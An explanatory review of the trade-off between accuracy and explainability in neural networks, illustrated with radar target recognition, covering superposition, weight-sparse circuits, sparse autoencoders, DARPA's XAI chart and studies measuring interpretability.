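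Whether sharing units reduces error depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of three features is present at strength 1 in a fraction p of inputs, independently of the others. A network that stores two features exactly and always outputs the average for the third has a mean squared error of p(1 − p). When all three share two units, the squared error is ½ when two features are present and 3 when all three are, which averages to 1.5p²(1 + p) over all inputs. At p = 0.05 this is about 0.004, twelve times smaller than the 0.048 from dropping a feature. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one third.

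Accuracy and readability really do pull against each other here. The layer with the smaller error has units that nobody can label. If we lay the first direction along the first unit, the two units compute

h₁ = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

h₂ = 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃

and someone watching the second unit sees it rise for one feature and fall for another. The conflict exists only at a fixed width, though. With three hidden units each feature could have its own, and the error would be zero.

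Larger layers have much more room for features to share channels. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so interference can stay small even when a layer stores many more features than it has channels. A-ConvNet's fourth layer has 128 channels. If it stored 1,000 features, a standard geometric bound requires only that some pair overlap by at least about 0.08, on a scale where perpendicular directions score 0 and identical ones score 1.

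Shared directions can also make a simple test for a feature's presence misleading. Shi and colleagues analyze two features stored in opposite directions of a single unit. If each is present 5% of the time, a ReLU decoder recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers only 50%, however rare the features are, so an engineer who relied on a linear test could wrongly conclude that the network had not stored the feature.

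Researchers have not settled how much of the difficulty in real networks comes from superposition. Elhage and colleagues themselves call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Mixed (polysemantic) units are also weaker evidence of superposition than they look, because they can arise without it. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features start with one unit each. If the two directions are rotated by 45°, both units respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the two features still occupy two dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which polysemantic units arose by accident, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity. To establish superposition in a trained network, researchers need to know its features, which they usually have to estimate from the same activity they are trying to explain.

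Some researchers doubt that features are directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues that this assumption will give only a partial understanding of a nonlinear network, and proposes studying the network's linear pieces instead. The question is even more open for radar, because the demonstrations use synthetic data and most work on trained networks concerns language and photographs. A network that separates ten vehicles on grass may need fewer features than one that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, in which case fewer features would share each unit, but this is a guess.

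### Units in no particular order

Training A-ConvNet twice on the same chips from different random starts produces different weights, even if the two networks label every chip alike. Part of the difference is only in the order of the filters. Swapping the third and seventh filters of the first layer, along with their constants, leaves every value from the second layer onward unchanged if the weights that each second-layer filter applies to those two channels are also swapped.

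In matrix form, a permutation matrix P reorders the layer. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) gives the new weights as

W′ₗ = PWₗ, b′ₗ = Pbₗ, W′ₗ₊₁ = Wₗ₊₁Pᵀ

Reordering a hidden layer's units by a permutation matrix P leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it can be applied before or after the reordering, and PᵀP cancels in the next layer. A-ConvNet has hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 128 channels, so there are 16!·32!·64!·128!, or about 10³⁵³, orderings with identical outputs.

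The size of a weight is partly arbitrary as well. Since max(0, 2z) = 2·max(0, z), one can double all the weights into a unit, double its constant, and halve all the weights out of it without changing the network's output. We therefore cannot tell whether a weight of 0.8 is large or small without knowing the weights around it.

Units in the same position can therefore respond to different features in different training runs. If channel 7 responds to gun barrels in one network, there is no reason to expect the same of channel 7 in another. A tester who has approved one set of weights cannot check a retrained network by comparing the two sets number by number.

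But the figure of 10³⁵³ does very little to explain why a single network is hard to read. Once training ends, channel 7 stays where it is, and anyone can study what it responds to. Similarly, the 720 templates in Lincoln Laboratory's matcher, each stored with its label, could go into memory in any of 720! (about 10¹⁷⁴⁶) orders without changing any decision, and an analyst could still read every template.

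Researchers can also partly undo the reordering. Git Re-Basin looks for the order in which the units of one network best match those of another. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) reports that, after this reordering, the error stayed almost constant along a straight line between the weights of two networks trained independently on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. This would be unlikely if the matched units had unrelated functions.

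Matching more than two networks is harder. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, argue that the earlier evidence shows only that each pair of networks has an ordering of units that works for that pair. A single ordering per network that matches it to all the others at once would be more useful, because it would provide something like a standard numbering of units. They found that, for three networks, the rise in error along the path shrank as the networks became wider, which suggests that such an ordering may exist under some conditions.

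### Questions that take too long to answer

An operator who doesn't understand the units might still settle for answers to specific questions, such as which smallest change to the input would have changed the label. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of model by how hard such questions are for a computer to answer. The models it considers take yes-or-no features and return yes or no.

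For a single weighted sum, even one with a thousand features, the smallest change that alters the decision can be found by removing features in order of their points, highest first, until the decision changes. Suppose a classifier gives 3 points for a long vehicle, 4 for a turret and 2 for tracks, subtracts 5, and reports a tank if the total is zero or more. A vehicle with all three features scores 4. Without the turret it scores 0, which still counts as a tank. Without the turret and the length it scores −3, so the smallest change is to remove two features.

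A network has no such shortcut in general, because its units can compute logical operations. When inputs are 0 or 1, max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) equals 1 only if every input is 1, which is logical AND, and max(0, 1 − x) is NOT. Layers of these units can reproduce any logical formula, so a method that quickly answered questions about every network could also quickly solve famous problems about formulas, and nobody has found a fast method for those problems. Barceló and colleagues obtained the following results, where "fast" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

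| Question | Decision trees | One weighted sum | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes alter the label? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these features alone settle the label? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Do some k features settle the label? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

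The names in the table refer to classes of problems with no known fast method. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. By the same kind of comparison, the first question is harder for deep networks of 36 layers than for shallow ones of 6, under a standard assumption and with a limit on the precision of the weights.

The results fit the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than networks, but not in every case. It is hard to find the smallest set of features that determines a decision tree's label. Counting is also hard for a single weighted sum, but Barceló and colleagues show that a fast method can approximate the count, whereas for networks even an approximation is hard.

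Other accurate models have this problem too. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies collections of decision trees, such as the boosted trees that O'Shea, Roy and Clancy used as their baseline for radio signals. Finding the smallest set of features that determines the label is computationally hard even for a fixed number of trees. When there are few trees, it is quick to find a set that no longer determines the label if any feature is removed, though a smaller set may exist. The computation required can grow steeply with the number of trees. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) likewise questions the assumption that access to the inner workings of a tree or rule list makes its decisions easy to explain.

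A-ConvNet takes a radar chip of 7,744 pixels, and there are about 2 × 10³² ways to choose ten of them, too many to test. Within one linear piece of the network, the search would again only require sorting. It is hard because changing ten pixels might move the input into other pieces, all of which have to be considered.

These worst-case results, however, show only that no known fast method works on some networks. A particular network trained on MSTAR might be much easier to analyze. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, which most people understand in terms of human readers. Computational complexity explains why exact, guaranteed answers about a network are hard to compute, but not why a person fails to follow the network. People readily call a single weighted sum interpretable, even though the last question in the table is computationally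 hard to answer for it.

### Testing people on single units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people understand the units of nine networks that classify photographs, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Superposition was one reason to expect the units of larger networks to be easier to understand, because when a network has more units, fewer features have to share each one.

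Participants recruited online saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. The example images were photographs in one condition and, in the other, synthetic images that a program had adjusted step by step to activate the unit as strongly as possible. The experiment covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

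People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were real photographs. Their scores did not depend on the networks' own accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85%. Scores declined with network accuracy only when the examples were synthetic.

The abstract of Zimmermann and colleagues' paper describes modern models as "sacrificing interpretability for accuracy", while the body finds "no practically relevant" differences between the models. The second description fits the data better. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored lower than the much older GoogLeNet, but with real photographs most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. The evidence for a decline with synthetic images comes from fewer networks, because Zimmermann and colleagues found no method of generating such images that they trusted for the two transformers.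 Other researchers had developed the method they used mainly on GoogLeNet, so some of the decline may reflect how well the method suits a network rather than how readable the network's units are, even though Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its main settings for each network.

A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because each trial tested them only on the two photographs that activated the unit most and least in the whole data set. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation, scores fell sharply with real examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones.

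The experiment therefore gives little evidence that more accurate networks have less readable units, and none that larger networks have more readable ones. It can't test the broader trade-off between performance and explainability, because all nine networks are black boxes, with no interpretable model for comparison. It also treats each unit as representing one feature. If features are directions across several units, people may score badly on a network's units even though they would easily recognise its features.

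### From single weights to whole networks

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe the weights of small language models one at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A second language model then wrote short rules, in computer code, describing where the weight mattered. One weight, for example, mattered mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

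To test a rule, the researchers switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to restore at least 75% of the lost performance and cover no more than half of the text, and its opposite could restore at most 25%. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rules held up reliably across ten further samples of text. Two of the models are dense, meaning nearly all their weights are in use. In the two sparse models, training had forced about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero.

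| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Story model, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Story model, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Code model, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |

In the first row, about one weight in eight in Pythia-70m had a rule that fitted the text it came from, but only one in 250 had a rule that passed the strictest test. An explanation can therefore easily look right and still fail. Part of the reason may be that removing a single weight from a dense model very rarely had a large effect on the predictions, and a weight with almost no effect leaves a rule almost nothing to describe. This suggests that a single weight is usually the wrong unit to interpret in an ordinary network.

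Most attempts to reverse-engineer networks therefore look for features or circuits, which are groups of connected parts that together carry out one job. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early work on photographs, in which researchers found in 2014 that the first layers of a convolutional network detected edges and that deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. Researchers later traced circuits for narrow tasks in language models, such as adding whole numbers. By mid-2024 they were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. A sparse autoencoder is an added network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list.

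Finding a feature in a network does not show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from showing that a layer contains some information to predicting how the network will behave in new situations. A researcher might be able to read a tank's orientation from a hidden layer of a radar network even if the network's class label does not depend on it. To test whether the label depends on orientation, the researcher would have to change the stored orientation and see whether the label changed. High scores can be misleading at the lower levels of the scale. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

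Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They also list as an open problem extending current methods beyond transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. This especially affects radar, where many of the networks in use, including A-ConvNet, are convolutional.

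## Networks forced to use few connections

If dense connections and shared units make networks hard to understand, a network with few connections should be easier to understand, and any loss of performance can be measured. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Their networks were small language models that predict Python code, so the results apply to radar only by analogy.

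### Training with most weights at zero

After each step of gradient descent, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first and fewer as training goes on, until only about one in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. The program still computes a gradient for every weight, so a weight set to zero can become nonzero again if it later becomes useful. Each unit ends up connected to only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread one feature across many units.

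The researchers then measured how much of the network is needed for each of 20 simple tasks. Each task is a choice between two continuations of a piece of code, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each one, a pruning program searches for the smallest part of the network that can still do the task. The program switches units off by freezing them at their average activity. It learns which units to freeze by minimising a penalty that rises with wrong answers and with the number of units left on. The remaining units are the nodes of a circuit, and the nonzero weights between them are its edges.

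The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Freezing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so those nodes are necessary for it.

### Two circuits a person can follow

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one unit becomes positive at any opening quotation mark, and a second becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head, which copies information from one position in the text to another, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The network uses that value to choose the matching closing mark. These components have 41 edges connecting them to the whole network, so the 9 in the circuit account for a sizeable share of what they do.

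A second circuit determines whether a list of numbers should end with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention head averages that signal over all the preceding text, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough to require two closing brackets.

Anyone who knows this can predict when the model will fail. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, one bracket among 20 pieces of text averages 0.05, and so do two brackets among 40. A long nested list should therefore look like a short simple one. When Gao and colleagues lengthened the lists, the full, unpruned model did start to leave out the second bracket. They also made it add a bracket by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed this way on long lists.

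A tester certifying a radar system would want predictions like these about conditions nobody has measured, but making them took considerable work. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

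### The measured curve

Gao and colleagues plotted each model's error in predicting code, their measure of capability, against the average number of edges in its circuits. At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. When the number of nonzero weights was fixed, wider models had smaller circuits and made better predictions.

The earlier example of three features in two units shows how both can happen. Each feature is present in 5% of inputs, with strength 1, and the layer must store all three well enough to recover them.

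| Units | Nonzero weights into the layer | Mean squared error | What the units store |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.004 | both units mix features |
| 2 | 3 | 0.005 | one unit has its own feature, the other mixes two |
| 2 | 2 | 0.048 | one feature each, with the third dropped |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | one feature each |

The layers in the first three rows have the same number of units, and removing weights makes them easier to read but raises their error. The layer in the last row has one more unit and fewer nonzero weights than the first, yet it is both readable and exact. A wider layer has more places for the same number of weights, so fewer features have to share a unit.

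The extra width requires more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in a sparse network are scattered. An H100, a common processor for this work, does about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Better programs could close part of the gap, but the researchers expect that sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones. An engineer with a fixed amount of computation must therefore still trade performance against explainability, although more computation can improve both.

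Gao and colleagues say it is also still hard to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

The shape of the curve depends on how explainability is measured. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a stand-in for human understanding. They also measured how well the circuits still worked when each node was limited to two values, so that a person would only need to explain when the node is on. By that measure, models of a given size generally became easier to explain with more nonzero weights, the reverse of the result for circuit size. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but usually made the circuits larger.

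### Small circuits that mislead

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and on the third only some of them did. But Drori also found several cases where a small circuit does not show what the full model does.

Pruning can evidently build a mechanism by selectively removing parts of a model. One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The full model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, in which the correct word is "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

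Another test used sentences that mention two people, where the model must pick "him" or "her" to refer to the first. Drori pruned with examples in which the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by using either name. When both people were of the same sex, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong because they had kept a shortcut that the full model did not rely on.

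The 16-fold difference in circuit size depends on pruning, so these results weaken it as evidence that sparse models are easier to understand. They affect the bracket circuit less, because the failure it predicted occurred in the unpruned model. Drori also switched units off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits. Those circuits would have been larger, with around 100 nodes just to choose a pronoun. Drori attributes the problems to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is worthwhile.

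### Testing the weights one at a time

The single-weight test by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim does not use pruning. They applied it to a sparse code model from Gao and colleagues and to two story models from Drori, one sparse and one dense. The story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. In the sparse one, 9.6% of nonzero weights had a rule that passed the strictest test, compared with 1.5% in the dense one.

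The descriptions were also more stable in the sparse models. When the researchers scored the same weights on ten different samples of text, lasting differences between weights accounted for 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m, a dense model. The rest was chance. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on predictions passed the strictest test.

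One unit in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The separate rules for these weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits, so the weights describe the unit in more detail than the label "detects numbers".

Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the test. Some may have a simple purpose that the test cannot express, because its rules are short and the ones it produced depended on only a few neighbouring words. None could describe being inside an open string, for example. The pass rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the four models under test always ranked in the same order. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

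### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse training has to start from scratch, so it cannot explain a network that is already in use. Gao and colleagues tried to address this by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with simple translations between their layers. When they changed the sparse model's internal record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on punctuation at the end of a line.

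Sparse autoencoders are a more common way to study a finished network, and they leave its weights alone. If h is the list of the layer's values for one input, the autoencoder computes a longer list z, most of whose entries should be zero, and then rebuilds h from it:

z = ReLU(Ah + b), ĥ = Dz

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and z gives the strength of each feature in this input. Training adjusts A, b and D to minimise

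‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt values. The second penalises active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer active. Barez and colleagues explain that the columns of D are usually fixed at length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D without using fewer features.

In the example with three features and two units, an autoencoder with three entries in z could learn the three directions and give each feature its own entry, even though neither unit represents a single feature. People then name each feature by looking at the inputs that most activate its entry.

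The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If one feature is present at strength 1 and the autoencoder has its direction exactly right, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimated strength is 0.9, so the reconstruction of h is 10% too small. One remedy is to drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. Other faults are harder to fix. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features may almost never activate, and several may represent the same thing.

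### What the reconstruction loses

Reading a layer with a sparse autoencoder doesn't change the network's performance. To check the explanation, researchers replace the layer's activations h with the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ and run the rest of the network. Any drop in performance shows that the listed features miss something the network uses, so the drop measures how faithful the explanation is to the network.

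A common score sets the drop against the damage from blanking the whole layer:

share recovered = (P_ĥ − P₀) / (P_h − P₀)

where P_h is the network's normal performance, P_ĥ its performance with the rebuilt values, and P₀ its performance with the layer set to zero. A high share can hide a serious loss. Suppose a radar network scores 99%, falls to 10% with one layer blanked, and recovers 95% of the difference. Its accuracy is then 10 + 0.95 × 89, or about 94.6%, so it makes more than five times as many errors as before. Nobody could claim that the listed features account for the original network's last few points of accuracy.

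A small error in rebuilding h does not guarantee a small loss either. The features that separate two similar vehicles may account for only 1% of the variation in a layer, and an autoencoder can ignore them with little increase in its reconstruction error. Barez and colleagues report that better reconstruction with few features does not reliably make an autoencoder more useful for later tasks.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) ran a slightly different test on medical images in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They used sparse features to rebuild up to 94.1% of the variation in the final image summaries from large networks. When they replaced the summaries with just ten of these features, they recovered up to 87.8% of the performance on later tasks. That is a lot for a list short enough to read, but it is the best case, and the lost performance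 would matter to someone choosing between radar classifiers a percentage point apart.

Some researchers question whether a separate autoencoder is needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that one type of unit in language models describes their activity about as sparsely as an autoencoder does. Even when the features are good, the connections between them can be hard to interpret. According to a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for this research, a large weight may link two features that never occur together, suggesting a role it does not have. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao gives this problem as the main reason to make the weights themselves sparse, despite the drawbacks.

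### Images, radar and radio

Preprint searches turned up no sparse autoencoder applied to an already trained radar or radio network, and no image network trained with sparse weights to make it interpretable. The closest work uses other kinds of images. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers and tests the features by changing them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to pictures of aircraft. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to numerical summaries of places on the Earth's surface, which can draw on satellite radar but describe terrain rather than vehicles.

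Two other studies built sparse features into the network itself. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) did so in a convolutional network for galaxy images. *Biologically Inspired Radio Signal Feature Extraction with Sparse Denoising Autoencoders* (2016) classified radio modulations with autoencoders, some of which had a penalty on active units. Because the autoencoder was part of the classifier, the study offers little guidance on interpreting a different classifier.

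It would be reasonable to try sparse training on radar networks. Gao and colleagues find it challenging to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, but A-ConvNet has only about 300,000 parameters, so the extra computation would probably be manageable. If one parameter in a hundred were kept, the network would have about 3,000, or 12 per filter. It is unknown whether it would still score 99% on MSTAR.

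A sparse autoencoder might be harder to train on the same network. A-ConvNet's fourth layer produces 128 values at each of nine positions, so the 2,747 training chips would give the autoencoder about 25,000 examples. With eight features per channel, a typical ratio for language models, the autoencoder would have about 263,000 parameters, nearly as many as A-ConvNet and about ten per example.

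## How the trade-off is drawn and how it has been measured

The best-known picture of the trade-off comes from slides that DARPA showed to prospective bidders on 11 August 2016. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) plotted families of machine-learning techniques with prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. The plot places deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end, and also includes random forests, support vector machines and other families. It is headed "Explainability (notional)".

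*DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reprinted the chart and again called it notional. Neither version has a scale, and the positions are not based on data. The accompanying text is more careful than the chart. It says there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable.

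*Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) combined several similar charts by other authors into one typical ordering, from most accurate to most explainable: deep networks, ensembles (models that combine many smaller ones), support vector machines, decision trees and linear regression. The charts largely agreed, but nobody had checked them against real data or asked users.

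### What DARPA drew the chart for

Gunning used the chart to ask for research that would escape it. His next slides added three strategies for making models more explainable while keeping their performance high:

- Deep explanation changes a network or its training so that it learns features people can recognise. Another version trains a second network to write explanations of the first, much as networks write captions for photographs.
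- Interpretable models are techniques that learn a more structured model from the start, such as a list of rules with probabilities attached.
- Model induction treats any finished model as a black box, observes how its outputs respond to different inputs, and infers a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way.

Model induction doesn't alter the original model, so it can't reduce its performance. If an added explanation counts as explainability, a network can move towards the explainable end of the chart without losing accuracy. But the simpler model that induction produces only approximates the original, and the chart doesn't show how closely.

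The programme began in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. DARPA is unlikely to have funded four years of this work if it thought the trade-off was unavoidable, so the chart makes more sense as a description of the techniques available in 2016.

### Three claims that share the chart

People use the same picture to support claims that need quite different evidence.

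| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Across existing types of model, the more accurate ones are usually harder to explain | A broad comparison of models and tasks that finds no such pattern |
| Limit | On a given task, with given resources, no sufficiently explainable model performs as well as the best black box | One model that does |
| Necessity | On some tasks, better performance always requires less explainability | Good explainable models for every real task |

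*Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) carefully limits the necessity claim to some real-world tasks, for which "increasing the performance of the model necessarily decreases the explainability", and vice versa. Most counterexamples don't disprove this claim because it covers only some tasks. The matched filter, for example, shows only that the trade-off doesn't hold for every task. Proving the claim for even one task is also hard, because it would require ruling out every untried explainable model.

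The word "necessarily" needs some care too. A half-trained network usually becomes more accurate with further training, and it does not become any harder to read. The claim is plausible only for models that are already as good as they can be at their level of explainability. If P(m) is the performance of model m and E(m) its explainability, the best performance available at explainability e or higher is

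f(e) = max { P(m) : E(m) ≥ e }

Raising e can only rule out models, so f can only stay level or fall. The question for each task is whether f falls, and by how much. For the known pulse, f stays level all the way to the matched filter. For radar vehicle recognition, nobody knows the shape of f.

Crook and colleagues then revise the trade-off to include development time. They say it holds for a fixed amount of time, but a team with more time may be able to improve both performance and explainability. The sparse language models of Gao and colleagues followed the same pattern, with computation in place of time.

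Designing good features by hand can take months of expert work, so Crook and colleagues argue that a fair test would give another team the same amount of time to reverse-engineer a black box. They direct this argument partly at Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues that interpretable models can match black boxes on most real tasks.

Crook and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the highest weighted sum of performance and explainability, with weights that depend on the risks of the task. This is a sensible way to frame an engineering decision, but the sum is meaningful only if the engineer can say how many points of accuracy one unit of explainability is worth.

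### What the axes measure

The vertical axis has units, but a chart that gives each type of model a single height can't show how performance varies from test to test. VGG11 and VGG19 ranked in the opposite order on SAMPLE from their order on MSTAR, and the kind of network that led ATRNet-STAR's standard test did badly when the scene changed.

Explainability, the horizontal axis, has no agreed unit. Garouani and colleagues describe the lack of standard quantitative measures as a basic obstacle, because researchers cannot say which of two closely related explanation methods is more useful for a given purpose. Studies therefore use proxies, and the choice of proxy can change the result.

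**Model size** is the easiest measure to count. Most people would find 300,000 weights harder to follow than 300, but a matched filter for a 1,000-sample pulse has 1,000 weights, which an engineer can recognise at a glance as the pulse. According to Crook and colleagues, explainability also depends on whether the model's internal quantities mean anything to people and how much its features interact. Gao and colleagues found that one of their trends for sparse language models reversed under a different measure, even though size had seemed a natural one to use.

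**The number of rules** is a suitable measure for trees and rule lists. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, says people can comprehend at most about seven rules or nodes. However, it is not obvious whether to count every test in a tree or only those applied to one case. A full decision tree that is five levels deep contains 31 tests but applies only five of them to any one case. It might therefore be easier for an operator checking a single label than for a tester who must approve the whole tree.

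A short rule can still be hard to understand. The modulation rule described earlier has only two thresholds, but they apply to a fourth-order cumulant, which means nothing to someone who has not studied signal statistics. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) measures this difficulty with a questionnaire in which people rate how well they understand each input feature on a five-point scale. A feature's score is its average rating. The score does not measure whether people can follow the reasoning that uses those features.

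**User ratings** work for any kind of model and are easy to collect. They measure whether people feel they understand the model, which may have little to do with whether they do.

**Success at predicting the model** is a stricter test, because someone who understands a model should be able to tell what it will do. The raw score can mislead when the model is accurate. Suppose a radar network labels 99% of chips correctly. A person who recognises every vehicle, and knows nothing about the network, can predict 99% of its labels by giving the right answer each time. A better score measures how much of the remaining gap the explanation closes:

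gain = (share predicted − share predicted without explanation) / (1 − share predicted without explanation)

If the explanation raises the accuracy of the person's predictions from 99% to 99.4%, the gain is 0.4 of a possible 1 percentage point, or 40%. The standard MSTAR test has 3,203 chips, so only the 32 or so that the network gets wrong can show whether the person has learned anything. A random sample of 50 chips would probably include at most one of them.

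All-or-nothing scoring also treats small and large errors alike. If a network gives the T-72 a probability of 0.49 and another tank 0.48, a person who predicts that the network will choose the other tank is nearly right but scores the same as one who predicts a bulldozer. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that traditional ways of scoring predictions can give misleading results. They tested an alternative called "Loss in Value" with 69 participants to find out which people their explanations helped, and when.

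**Task performance**, meaning whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it, matters most to an employer. Some earlier studies had found improvements, while others had found almost no effect or even harm, so Haag pooled data from 4,589 participants in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*.

DARPA planned to use several of these measures together. Gunning and Aha list user satisfaction, the accuracy of the user's mental model, task performance, appropriate trust and, optionally, the ability to correct the system. They say that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation works, although automatic scoring would be convenient. The evaluation plan compared the same system with full, partial and no explanations, and with a leading system that could not produce explanations.

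These measures do not fit the chart very well because they depend on the model, the explanation and the user together. A decision tree could score differently with a radar engineer than with a new analyst, but the chart gives it a single fixed position. In a talk summarised in *Explainability in Focus*, a report from the German computer-science centre Dagstuhl, Simone Stumpf asked why so many studies measure explainable AI wrongly. She recalled that the 2016 vision was to help people with little knowledge of AI understand a system well enough to trust it appropriately. A high satisfaction rating is not enough to show that users understand the system better or that their trust in it is appropriate.

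### Asking medical students

Herm and colleagues measured both performance and explainability on two medical data sets, so their results apply to radar only by analogy. HEART contains 13 measurements for each of 303 patients, and the task is to determine whether a patient has heart disease. BRAIN contains 3,762 magnetic resonance images of 224 × 224 pixels, and the task is to determine whether an image shows a tumour.

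The researchers trained five types of model on each set. The decision trees were five or six levels deep and the random forests had 100 trees. The deep network for HEART had eight hidden layers, and the one for BRAIN was a convolutional network with 13. The researchers measured accuracy by cross-validation, dividing the data into fifteen parts and testing on each part after training on the other fourteen.

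To measure explainability, they recruited medical students online. After removing careless answers, they had 100 participants for HEART and 101 for BRAIN. The students saw a prediction from each model and a picture of whatever explanation that type of model provides by itself. They rated the explanation from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) without seeing the models' accuracy.

| Model | HEART accuracy | HEART median rating | BRAIN accuracy | BRAIN median rating |
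|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
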